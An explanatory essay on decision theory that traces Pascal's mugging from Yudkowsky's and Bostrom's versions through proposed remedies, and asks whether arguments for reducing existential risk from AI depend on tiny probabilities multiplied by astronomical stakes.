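# Is AI Risk a Pascal's Mugging? The Objection and the Reply from Expert Probability Estimates

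## What is Pascal's mugging?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. A stranger asks for a small sum of money and promises an enormous reward in return, or threatens enormous harm if refused. He is almost certainly lying, but he can make the promise as large as he likes. A person who weighs every outcome strictly by its probability therefore seems bound to pay once the promise is large enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, coined the name in 2007. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom presented the case as a short dialogue in the journal *Analysis*.

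Critics now use the term "Pascal's mugging" against people who work to prevent an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. They say the argument for this work, like the stranger's, multiplies a tiny probability by a gigantic stake. Defenders reply that in surveys, machine-learning researchers put the probability at several per cent, which is not tiny. Judging between them requires a fairly exact understanding of the original case, which requires some arithmetic about ordinary bets.

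### Expected value, credence and utility

Suppose it costs a dollar to bet on a fair coin toss that pays three dollars for heads and nothing for tails. The player has an even chance of gaining two dollars or losing one. The expected value of a choice is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes, so the expected value of playing is (½ × 2) + (½ × −1), or 50 cents. Not playing has an expected value of zero, so a person who follows the standard rule of taking the option with the highest expected value plays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* introduces the rule with this bet, then lowers the prize for heads to two dollars. Playing now also has an expected value of zero, so the rule favors neither choice.

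We know the probabilities for a fair coin, but we don't know them for most decisions, so decision theorists usually use a credence, the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Someone who hears a wizard's offer has no statistics on how often wizards pay, but can still have a credence that this one will, and the calculation needs only that credence.

In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli imagined a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The average payout is 10,000 ducats, 1,000 more than the price, whoever buys the ticket. Yet a rich man would be sensible to buy it and a pauper would not, because an extra ducat matters less to someone who already has plenty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, theorists therefore measure outcomes in utility, a number for how good an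 outcome is. To find the expected utility of a choice, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results, just as they would with money.

Bernoulli's point protects people from strangers who promise huge sums of money. If the millionth ducat is worth very little, promising another million soon stops making an offer more attractive. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both avoid this limit by having their muggers use lives and happy days instead of money, since many people think these do not lose value as their number grows.

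### From the wager to the mugging

Pascal's mugging is named after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, who argued that people should bet that God exists. A believer gains infinite happiness if God exists and gives up only something finite if not. Multiplying an infinite reward by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected value, so even someone who seriously doubts that God exists does best to believe.

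The infinite reward makes the argument powerful, but it also opens it to the objection philosophers have generally thought most important, which concerns rival gods. Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason just as well this way, and it is easy to invent other gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. Each offers an infinite reward, so betting on any of them has the same infinite expected value, and the calculation gives no reason to pick the Catholic God over the others.

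Infinite values also make very different choices come out equal. Suppose someone tosses a coin and bets on God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so by Pascal's reckoning the coin-tosser does as well as the believer. So does a person who ignores the whole question, as long as there is some chance that she ends up believing anyway. If the calculation also includes a god who hands out infinite punishment, the total can become infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Philosophers have proposed repairs, such as breaking ties between gods by betting on the most probable one. But a reader who dislikes Pascal's conclusion can always decline to put infinite values into the calculation.

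In Yudkowsky's blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a computer program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. (The Matrix, in the film of that name, is a simulated world whose inhabitants take it for the real one.) The number of victims, written in a notation devised by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, is finite but far larger than anything in ordinary science.

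One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), which is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion layers tall, three to the power of three to the power of three and so on. Written out, that number would have far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe (about 10^80, by Yudkowsky's count).

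The stranger's number, 3^^^^3, has one more arrow. It belongs to a sequence of towers of threes in which the value of each tower sets the height of the next. The first term is 3. The second is a tower three layers tall, which equals the 7.6 trillion above. The third is a tower 7.6 trillion layers tall, which equals 3^^^3. The number 3^^^^3 is the term in position 3^^^3.

When the stake is this large, ordinary disbelief makes no noticeable difference to the expected value. Yudkowsky's example is a probability written as a decimal point, enough zeros to fill the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that probability still gives, for all practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

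Nor do rival possibilities cancel as easily as rival gods did. Perhaps the stranger is perverse and will kill his simulated people only if he *does* get the money. Fine, but with finite numbers that possibility has to match the original one exactly. If one is more probable than the other by even a minute margin, the margin multiplied by 3^^^^3 swamps everything else in the calculation. (Some philosophers still think a version of the reply can work: Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, defend a "many muggers" response modelled on the many gods.)

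In the post, Yudkowsky was asking how an AI ought to reason. He made no argument about the danger of AI, gave no estimate of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and didn't ask anybody to help prevent one. He had in mind a formal method, Solomonoff induction, which gives each hypothesis a starting probability based on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Longer programs get lower probabilities. A universe with wizards outside it needs a long program, so the stranger's story starts out very improbable. But the method counts only the length of the program and ignores how much time or memory it would use. A few symbols are enough to specify 3^^^^3, so the stranger can raise the number of his victims from five to 3^^^^3 while barely lowering the probability of his story.

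A person who hears the threat would keep the five dollars, but Yudkowsky worried about a machine that simply carries out the calculation. "An AI is its code," he wrote, and nothing guarantees that it would inspect that code, find it unreasonable and correct it. If a philosopher tried the trick on such a machine as a joke, it might give more weight to the wizard's hypothetical victims than to the fate of the actual Earth. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. He was more confident that one should not pay than he was in any theory that implies one should, and he invited philosophers reading his work to take up the problem.

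### Bostrom's dialogue

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the problem in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), which drops the computer science and the giant numbers and makes Pascal the victim.

The mugger in this version has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will return tomorrow with double its contents. Pascal declines, and declines again when the mugger offers ten times the contents. The mugger then asks how likely he is to keep his promise. Pascal suggests 1 in 1,000, and the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. The wallet holds ten livres, so the mugger is now promising 20,000 livres. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the offer has an expected value of 20 livres, twice what Pascal would hand over.

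Pascal reasonably replies that his 1 in 1,000 was for a promise of 100 livres. He thinks he is much less likely to get 20,000, because he doubts that the man has that much money. His credence falls as the promised sum grows, and the bet remains a bad one.

The mugger then switches from money to happy days of life, because he has heard that Pascal maximises expected utility and measures it in happy days. Pascal confirms this and adds that his utility function is unbounded, which means that more happiness never stops adding value, and that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000. He also rejects risk aversion, so he does not prefer a safe option to a gamble with the same expected value, and he values a happy day in the distant future as much as one tomorrow. The mugger remarks that he may not need the last two admissions, though they make things easier.

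At this stage nobody has mentioned magic, and Pascal is only stating general principles that sound quite reasonable. The principle that makes him vulnerable is his unbounded utility function. If he had said that no amount of happiness could be worth more to him than a billion happy days, the mugger's best possible offer would have an expected value of one ten-millionth of a day at the odds Pascal is about to give, and he would have had no reason to hand over his wallet.

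The mugger now reveals that he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension and can grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal's credence in this is about one in a quadrillion (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). The mugger then asks how probable it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. This figure is very low, but it covers promises of every size, and Pascal has named it before hearing what the promise is. He has therefore given up the defence that worked when they were talking about money, which was to lower his credence as the promise grew.

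The rest is multiplication. They agree that the ten livres are worth one happy day to Pascal. If the mugger promised 10 quadrillion happy days, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of getting them would be worth exactly one day, and the bet would be fair. Feeling generous, he promises 1,000 quadrillion:

(1,000 quadrillion × 1 / 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 happy days

The mugger puts the figure at "nearly 100", and Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics. Pascal finally objects that he has doubts about infinite values and about Pascal's Wager, but the mugger assures him that his powers are strictly finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

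The mugger wins by payoff inflation, raising the promised payoff until it makes up for whatever low probability the listener has named. Whether this must always work depends on how fast a sensible person's credence falls as the promises grow.

Yudkowsky thought Bostrom's numbers were too small to make the point. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a later post on the same problem, he notes that 1,000 quadrillion is only 10^18 and says he would be willing to put the probability that a random person is such a wizard below 1 in 10^18. At that credence, the expected value of the promised days is less than one day, so he keeps his money. The objection is fair when applied to Yudkowsky's own puzzle, which was about formal rules for setting probabilities, because modest numbers don't cause problems for those rules. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's dialogue, where the mugger waits for his victim to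 name a credence before he names the prize. He would have asked Yudkowsky for his credence and then promised more.

### What makes the case a mugging

In the dialogue, the mugger both names the payoff and gets the wallet. Pascal has no independent reason to think that 1,000 quadrillion happy days are available anywhere. The mugger picked that figure because it was big enough to win the argument. The case would be different if someone with no interest in the result had measured the payoff beforehand.

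The thought experiment also depends on most people finding the conclusion absurd. The reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, emphasises that paying the mugger seems "intuitively absurd" even though expected-value reasoning apparently requires it. A few philosophers accept that one should pay. They can argue that human brains represent very large and very small numbers badly, so a feeling of absurdity about them is poor evidence. Nearly everyone else takes the absurdity as the reason to think that there is a mistake in either the rule or the numbers Pascal fed into it.

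The probability must also be tiny, which is the feature people most often forget. By 2013 Yudkowsky regretted inventing the phrase, because people had begun to apply it to any charitable appeal with very high stakes, without asking whether the probability was low. High stakes are common in medicine and war, and it isn't gullible to take them seriously when the odds are reasonable.

In the alley, the relevant probability is the chance that handing over the wallet brings Pascal his happy days. A danger to the whole world involves two distinct probabilities. One is the baseline risk, often called p(doom), that the catastrophe happens. The other is the chance that a given action prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that only the chance of making a difference determines whether something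 is a mugging. When researchers answer a survey question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, they are estimating the baseline risk.

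## Why can a large enough payoff outweigh any small probability?

Let c stand for what the listener gives up, V for the payoff that the mugger promises, and p(V) for the listener's credence that a promise of that size will come good. Handing over the money has a positive expected value whenever

p(V) × V > c

or, dividing both sides by V, whenever the credence is above c/V. A mugger who doubles his promise halves the credence he needs. To be safe from payoff inflation, a listener needs a credence that falls at least as fast as 1/V, and goes on falling at that rate however high the mugger bids.

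Bostrom's Pascal at first correctly refuses to give a promise of 20,000 livres the same 1 in 1,000 probability he gave a promise of 100. His wallet holds ten livres, so handing it over for the larger promise has a negative expected value if he thinks the chance of being repaid is below 1 in 2,000. Baumann (2009) remarks in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger does not object to this reasoning.

Whether the bet is worth taking depends on how fast Pascal's credence falls as the promise grows. Even if his credence halved each time the promise quadrupled, a large enough promise would still make the bet worthwhile. At a million livres, his credence would be 1 in 100,000, and the bet would break even. At 100 million livres, it would be 1 in a million, and the bet would be worth 100 livres, ten times what his wallet holds.

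The mugger gets around Pascal's defence by asking for his credence that the mugger would keep every promise, however large. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion. Anyone who would keep every promise would keep a promise of V, so p(V) must be at least one in 10 quadrillion, however large V is.

If Pascal gives larger promises probabilities that sink towards zero, his credence that somebody can deliver arbitrarily large rewards has to be lower than all of them, which leaves only zero. He would have to be completely certain that nobody can. A person who starts from zero and updates by the ordinary rules of probability stays at zero, whatever he sees. Some philosophers accept this position, which is usually called dogmatism.

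### Why a preference for simple hypotheses does not help

Solomonoff induction, the principled method Yudkowsky had in mind for setting credences, does not by itself lower credences fast enough to offset larger payoffs. Each extra binary digit in the program that describes a hypothesis halves the hypothesis's probability. Going from 3^^^3 victims to 3^^^^3 takes one more arrow, which adds perhaps eight binary digits. The probability then falls by a factor of 256, while the number of victims rises by a factor too large to write out.

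In 2006, Yudkowsky discussed a variant of the problem with a few friends, including the mathematician Peter de Blanc. De Blanc (2007) then proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that the problem extends well beyond Solomonoff's method.

De Blanc models an agent's unknown environment as a function that takes a whole number (the agent's action) and returns a whole number (the result). The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. De Blanc assumes that the agent gives some positive probability to every computable function (one that a program could calculate) that fits the results so far. He also assumes that these probabilities have a computable floor, meaning that some program can take any of these functions and return a positive number no greater than that function's probability. The agent's utility has no limit, and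 its absolute size is always at least that of some unbounded computable function. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of the new input is undefined.

The proof finds payoffs that grow faster than any computable penalty can shrink them. De Blanc numbers all programs and defines B(x) as the largest output that any of the first x programs gives for the new input. This function is related to the Busy Beaver numbers, which grow too fast to compute, and de Blanc shows that B overtakes every computable function infinitely often. From a program with a huge output, he builds a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen, but whose result on the new input has a utility at least that large in absolute size. Because of the floor on probabilities, one divided by the hypothesis's probability can't exceed a certain computable function. B overtakes that function infinitely often,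 so infinitely many hypotheses have payoffs at least as large as one divided by their probability. Each of them adds or subtracts at least 1 when the agent calculates expected utility, and with infinitely many such terms, the sum never settles on a value.

The problem remains however quickly the lower limit on the probabilities falls. An agent could give the nth program a probability of about 1 in 3^^^^n, but a program can calculate that penalty too and produce a payoff large enough to outweigh it. The agent doesn't have to meet a mugger for this to matter. Its starting probabilities already include the wild hypotheses, so it can't work out the expected utility of handing over the wallet, keeping it, or doing something unrelated, such as having lunch.

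*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and cares about the whole sequence of its perceptions. De Blanc thought the assumption about perceptions was perhaps the most philosophically questionable, since it is like caring about how one's family appears rather than about one's family. One could avoid the result by dropping that assumption, having the agent consider fewer hypotheses, or giving it a utility function that no program can calculate. He suggested that the simplest repair may be to put a limit on utility.

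### Limiting how good an outcome can be

If no outcome can be worth more than some maximum M, then a promise with probability p of being kept can't be worth more than p × M, and the expected value sums converge. But the limit protects Pascal from the mugger only if it is fairly low. If he gives the promise a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, and accepting the deal would lose him one happy day, then M must be below 10 quadrillion happy days. If he sets M higher to avoid disregarding enormous goods, the mugger can win with a promise that stays under the limit.

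Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe what a limit does to choices in which no probability is small. Suppose that 10^10 extra years of happy life would take someone very close to the maximum. She has to choose between two bets on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Bet B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

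The extra years in bet B are worth almost nothing to her, because her utility was already near its maximum. If they are worth less to her than avoiding a second of misery, she prefers bet A, giving up an even chance of 10^70 times as many happy years.

How close the world is to the maximum can also depend on things nobody can affect. If a great many good lives were lived in distant galaxies long ago, the universe may already be close to the maximum, and greatly improving the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would then count for almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find that hard to believe. They are even more sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get, since another year of suffering does not seem less bad because many came before it.

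Even a limit on how much value a world can have does not stop long shots from being favored. In one example, historians in a utopia can't quite rule out an absurd conspiracy theory that the past was as miserable as our own world. If the theory is false, the world is already near its maximum value, and helping everybody alive adds very little. A policy that helps a few people only if the theory is true could therefore rank above one that helps everybody only if it is false.

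### Ignoring small probabilities

The other old remedy is to leave values alone and treat outcomes that are improbable enough as impossible. Daniel Bernoulli's cousin Nicolaus suggested it in a letter of 1714, and the naturalist Buffon took it up in 1777. More recently, Monton (2019) defended it in *How to avoid maximizing expected utility*.

The proposed thresholds differ widely. Writers on the subject usually put Buffon's at 1 in 10,000, roughly his estimate of the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day, which such men do not worry about. They put Monton's at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Bostrom's Pascal would keep his wallet under either threshold, but only narrowly under Monton's. He gives the mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping any promise, which is below Monton's threshold, but a 1 in 1 quadrillion chance of having magic powers at all, which is above it. A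 more persuasive mugger might have raised both probabilities.

Monton's argument for discounting small probabilities starts from the usual defence of maximizing expected value, that it works out best in the long run. Someone who takes the same good bet often enough will almost certainly average close to its expected value. But people have only one short life, and Pascal would have to accept the mugger's offer about 10 quadrillion times before he could expect one payout. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, grants that this argument has some force when people are choosing for themselves. He thinks it has less when they are trying to do good, because the state of the world depends on countless people's choices, and taking long shots may work out well across all of them.

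A threshold as high as Buffon's 1 in 10,000 has odd results in everyday life. The chance that a seat belt saves someone's life on one short drive is far below that, so she would have no reason to wear it on any such drive. Yet most people take the risk over a lifetime of driving seriously.

It is also unclear what counts as one outcome. Beckstead and Thomas consider an even chance of ten years of happy life. Those years could go in a vast number of slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold, and a person who ignored every one of them would see no value in the offer. They propose ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. This avoids the problem, but a very small difference in probability can still be decisive. If a chance of creating 10^80 lives lay a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold, and a chance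 of creating one life lay just above it, someone who discounts in this way would not prefer the first.

### Making large claims harder to believe

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why credence might fall at exactly the rate required. Suppose a stranger tells you that N lives depend on your decision. If that many people exist, only about one in N can be in the position of deciding for all the others. Before looking at any evidence, you should therefore give yourself at most about a 1 in N chance of being that person. Multiplying that chance by N lives gives an expected value of at most about one life, whether N is a thousand or 3^^^^3.

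This is usually called the leverage penalty. Combined with a complexity penalty, it also makes de Blanc's sum converge, because the size of the payoff cancels out and only the complexity penalty is left to sum. The combined penalty therefore has no computable floor of the kind his theorem assumes. It's less clear what to do about Bostrom's mugger, who promises all the happy days to Pascal alone. To cover him, Hanson's argument would have to count moments of life instead of people.

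In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky objected that no evidence could convince a listener who takes the penalty at face value that very large stakes are real. In his example, a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, 10^(10^100), and the listener puts the probability that the offer is real below one in a googolplex. The stranger then snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears in the sky. To raise the listener's credence to even odds, the silhouette would have to be about a googolplex times more likely if the story is true than if it is false. It can't be, because the chance that the listener is hallucinating is always much larger than one in a googolplex, so he still doesn't believe the stranger. For the same reason, he would have to reject any evidence that humanity could have an extremely large number of descendants, even if it came from careful experiments and involved only normal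 physics.

A defender of the penalty can answer that the listener may still act on the silhouette. Suppose the sight is a million times more likely if the stranger is honest. The listener's credence then rises from 1 in N to roughly a million in N, and multiplying by the N lives at stake gives an expected value of about a million lives. So he should act as though he could save a million people, whatever number the stranger named, while remaining almost certain that he can save nobody. Yudkowsky found this state of mind odd, but said he could see no better candidate than a leverage penalty combined with a complexity penalty.

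### Adjusting the estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, faced a similar problem when comparing charities, because the highest estimates of good done per dollar were often the least reliable. In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011), he argued that an estimate is only evidence about a charity's real value, so a donor should combine it with what she already knew about charities in general.

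To see how this works, measure the good done by a donation in some convenient unit, and suppose that before seeing the estimate the donor's beliefs follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She then receives an estimate x whose error is also normal, with a standard deviation of s. Her revised expectation is

x / (1 + s²)

The table applies the formula to increasingly large estimates, with an error that is first fixed, then equal to the estimate, and then a tenth of the estimate.

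| Estimate | Error of 1 | Error as large as the estimate | Error a tenth of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Karnofsky's point depends on the error growing with the estimate, which is a fair assumption about a made-up number. A bigger claim then soon becomes less attractive than a modest one. If the error stayed fixed, the adjustment would halve every estimate, and a mugger could compensate by claiming twice the payoff.

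The results in the last column are harder to accept. The donor cuts an estimate of 1,000 to 0.1 even though the measurement is accurate to within about 10 per cent. She does so because a normal curve gives almost no probability to anything a thousand standard deviations from the mean, which is a milder form of Yudkowsky's objection. If she instead applied the normal curve to orders of magnitude, with a spread of one order of magnitude in both her beliefs and the error, she would cut an estimate of a million to a central guess of about a thousand. That is more sensible for charities, since some really are hundreds of times better than others, but her guess would then rise without limit as the claims grew.

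Karnofsky agreed that the adjustment does not defeat the case for existential-risk charities as such, but he thought it defeated the case for any that relied on the size of the stakes and had no strong argument that they could make an impact. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) makes a related point in a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. After Pascal has lost his wallet, a friend advises him to allow for mistakes in his own calculations of expected utility.

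### A chain of small trades

The leverage penalty and Karnofsky's adjustment both give the listener reason to doubt the mugger's numbers. Beckstead and Thomas use a case with known odds to show that such doubt doesn't fully solve the problem.

You are on your deathbed, with no afterlife, and God gives you a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, and you accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², which is ten times as long for a chance only 0.1 per cent lower, and you accept that too. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 693 trades, the ticket is about as likely to fail as to work. After 10,000, it has about one chance in 22,000 of working. After 50,000, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working,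 and you die that night.

Each of those trades looked excellent, but the whole series looks insane because it turned a certain year of life into almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have one of three unwelcome features. It may be *reckless*, ranking any sure thing, however good, below an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough. It may be *timid*, sometimes ranking a gamble lower because its probability is slightly smaller, no matter how much larger its payoff is. Or it may violate transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

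Maximizing expected value is reckless unless value has a limit. Limits on value and thresholds for probability both make a person timid, and we can identify the trade at which she stops. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, she would accept the first 9,205 trades and turn down the 9,206th, which is as good a deal as the others except that it takes the probability below the threshold.

Recklessness has problems beyond how the devil's offer feels. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Whatever she wins will be finite, so she would rather have a fresh ticket. The gamble is therefore better than every one of its possible results, which seems impossible. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless people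 can construct gambles like this even if they reject expected utility theory, provided they accept that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well no matter what happens.

A reckless person must also accept Pascal's original wager. She prefers a tiny chance of some huge finite reward to any sure thing, and an infinite reward would be better still, so she also prefers a tiny chance of that. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a far-future civilisation that correctly believes, with near certainty, that infinite rewards are impossible. It could build a utopia, but if its members are reckless, it will probably spend nearly all its resources on research into infinite rewards for as long as any doubt remains.

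Someone who rejects transitivity could approve of each trade and still regret the whole series. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject it, but they think their argument could reasonably make someone more confident in doing so.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson calls the reckless position fanaticism and thinks people should accept it. On this view, for any probability above zero and any modest good, there is some good so large that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the modest good for certain. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets that are sure to save one person from malaria or fund speculative physics research that has a tiny chance of one day making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson admits that his own intuition is against funding the research.

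Wilkinson does not think intuitions about tiny probabilities deserve much trust. In one study he cites, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. People who treat a 1 per cent risk as zero are not reliable judges of a probability of one in a quadrillion. This weakens the case against fanaticism but gives no reason to accept it, so Wilkinson also argues that the alternatives are worse.

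One of them concerns scale. Suppose you prefer one gamble to another, and someone then doubles every payoff in both. Wilkinson thinks your preference should stay the same, since an extra life is worth as much when there are many lives as when there are few. People who think utility has an upper limit have to deny this, and may take a gamble at small stakes but refuse the same gamble at large ones. People who discount small probabilities can agree with Wilkinson about scale, but they have to accept the sudden jumps at the threshold.

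His most original argument is about the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose you reject fanaticism and judge that a particular long shot is no better than a safe option. You are also very unsure how much good and bad there was in the Indus Valley civilisation, which neither option can change. The total value of the world under either option includes this uncertain amount. If the uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals. That makes it better, by a principle that almost everyone accepts. But you also know that if you learned exactly what happened in the Indus Valley, you would return to your first judgement, whatever you learned. It seems irrational to judge the long shot better when you know that any possible discovery would reverse that judgement.

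The argument is clever, but it needs a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the safe option saves one life and the long shot has a one in a billion chance of success. With the Cauchy distribution, which Wilkinson uses as his example, a spread of a billion lives or more is enough to guarantee the result. The Cauchy also has such heavy tails that it has no mean, so a person who follows expected value can't calculate a total for either option.

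A simpler reply to the argument from scale is that how much risk is reasonable may depend on how much is at stake, so someone who is more cautious with a civilisation than with an afternoon may not be making a mistake. Fanatics must also deal with the St Petersburg gamble and the possibility that infinite rewards will dominate their decisions, so showing that the alternatives are strange does not prove them right. The debate continues in *Ethics*, which published Wilkinson's article and later *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (Bottomley and Williamson, 2024).

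### Cutting the payoff to an ordinary size

Someone deciding whether to respond to a real appeal for money or effort doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree. She can test whether the appeal depends on an inflated payoff by keeping the probability the same, replacing the enormous payoff with one of ordinary size, such as the lives of people alive today, and seeing whether the recommendation still holds. As in the mugging example, the relevant probability is the chance that her own action makes the difference.

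At a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, a promise of 1,000 happy days has an expected value of a ten-trillionth of a day, so Pascal loses by giving up a whole day for it. To break even, he would need a promise of 10 quadrillion days, or about 27 trillion years. Only the size of the promise favors the bet, so whether he should take it depends on whether fanaticism is correct.

Suppose engineers want $20 million to strengthen a dam above a city. They estimate that the work has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a collapse that would kill 100,000 people. That is an expected ten lives saved at $2 million each, which is within what rich countries commonly spend to save a life. Counting the millions of descendants those people could have over the centuries would make the expected benefit far larger, but the dam is worth strengthening without them, so the case for the work doesn't depend on inflating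 the payoff to make up for the low probability.

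## Why do critics say that AI risk is a Pascal's mugging?

The dam was worth strengthening for the sake of the people living below it. Many arguments for preventing human extinction also count everyone who might live afterwards, and this extra step reminds critics of the mugger. The calculation these critics quote comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), published four years after his dialogue.

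### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who considered peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and if everyone dies, the people who would have lived in that time will never exist.

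To measure this loss, Bostrom makes the simplifying assumptions that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived and whether or not the person already exists. If Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, there is room for 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. If humanity spreads to other stars, the estimate rises to at least 10^34 years. If most future minds run on computers instead of brains, it rises to at least 10^54 years, or 10^52 lives.

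He then multiplies the lowest and highest of these figures by a small cut in existential risk:

| | People on Earth | Minds on computers |
|---|---|---|
| Possible future lives | 10^16 | 10^52 |
| Credence in that figure | not discounted | 1 in 100 |
| Cut in existential risk | a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) | a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point (10^-20) |
| Expected lives saved | 10^8 | 10^30 |
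| Bostrom's stated result | at least 10^8 | 10^20 |

Bostrom's calculation for people on Earth is correct, but his other calculation understates the result by a factor of ten billion. He describes the result as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, which is 10^11 × 10^9, or 10^20 lives, but his figures give 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20, or 10^30.

The journalist Dylan Matthews made a slip of his own when he attacked the calculation in his Vox article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He wrote that the cut in risk would save 100 billion *more* lives than preventing the genocide of a billion people, but Bostrom had 100 billion *times* as many, so Matthews's figure is about a billionth of Bostrom's. Neither slip changes what a person who maximizes expected value should do, because even the smallest of the three results is enormous. But a calculation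 is hard to trust when an error that large doesn't affect its conclusion.

If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the cut of 10^-8 would still save an expected 80 lives, which could justify a good deal of spending. But the cut of 10^-20 would save less than a ten-billionth of a life in expectation, so only an astronomical payoff can make it matter. That cut is also ten thousand times smaller than the credence that Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger's promise.

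### Did Bostrom endorse the argument?

After the calculation, Bostrom writes that "one might consequently argue" that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. Matthews presents this as the judgement of "Bostrom and others". *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) attributes to Bostrom the principle that reducing existential risk should be the sole priority of altruists who care equally about all times. The paper rejects the principle for reasons unrelated to the mugging, mainly that people can also improve the far future in other ways.

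Bostrom is more cautious than that. He writes only that "one might argue" for the conclusion, and in a note he warns of unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances, citing his own dialogue about the mugger. His practical advice, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe, and he describes it as a rule of thumb at best. He also doesn't think the danger is remote. He reports that people who have studied the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, though he says these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement.

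But Bostrom clearly takes the argument seriously. In the next paragraph, he concludes that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humankind. Elsewhere he writes that the size of the stakes is perhaps the strongest reason for judging the total risk to be significant, so it is easy to see why critics think he relies on the stakes where he should rely on evidence about the probability. On the fairest reading, Bostrom endorses giving great weight to the far future but has doubts about how far the reasoning extends to minute probabilities. He uses the billionth of a billionth to illustrate how large the stakes are, not to estimate what a real project could achieve.

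### Comparing the two arguments

| | The mugging | The argument from astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Who names the payoff? | The mugger, after hearing his victim's credence | Researchers, before they know what credence a donor will name |
| What fixes its size? | Whatever it takes to win the bet | Estimates of how long humanity could last and how far it could spread |
| What supports the probability? | The mugger's word | Arguments about how advanced AI would behave, and the judgement of people who study it |
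| Who gains if the listener agrees? | The mugger | Present and future people, if the work succeeds, and the people paid to do it |

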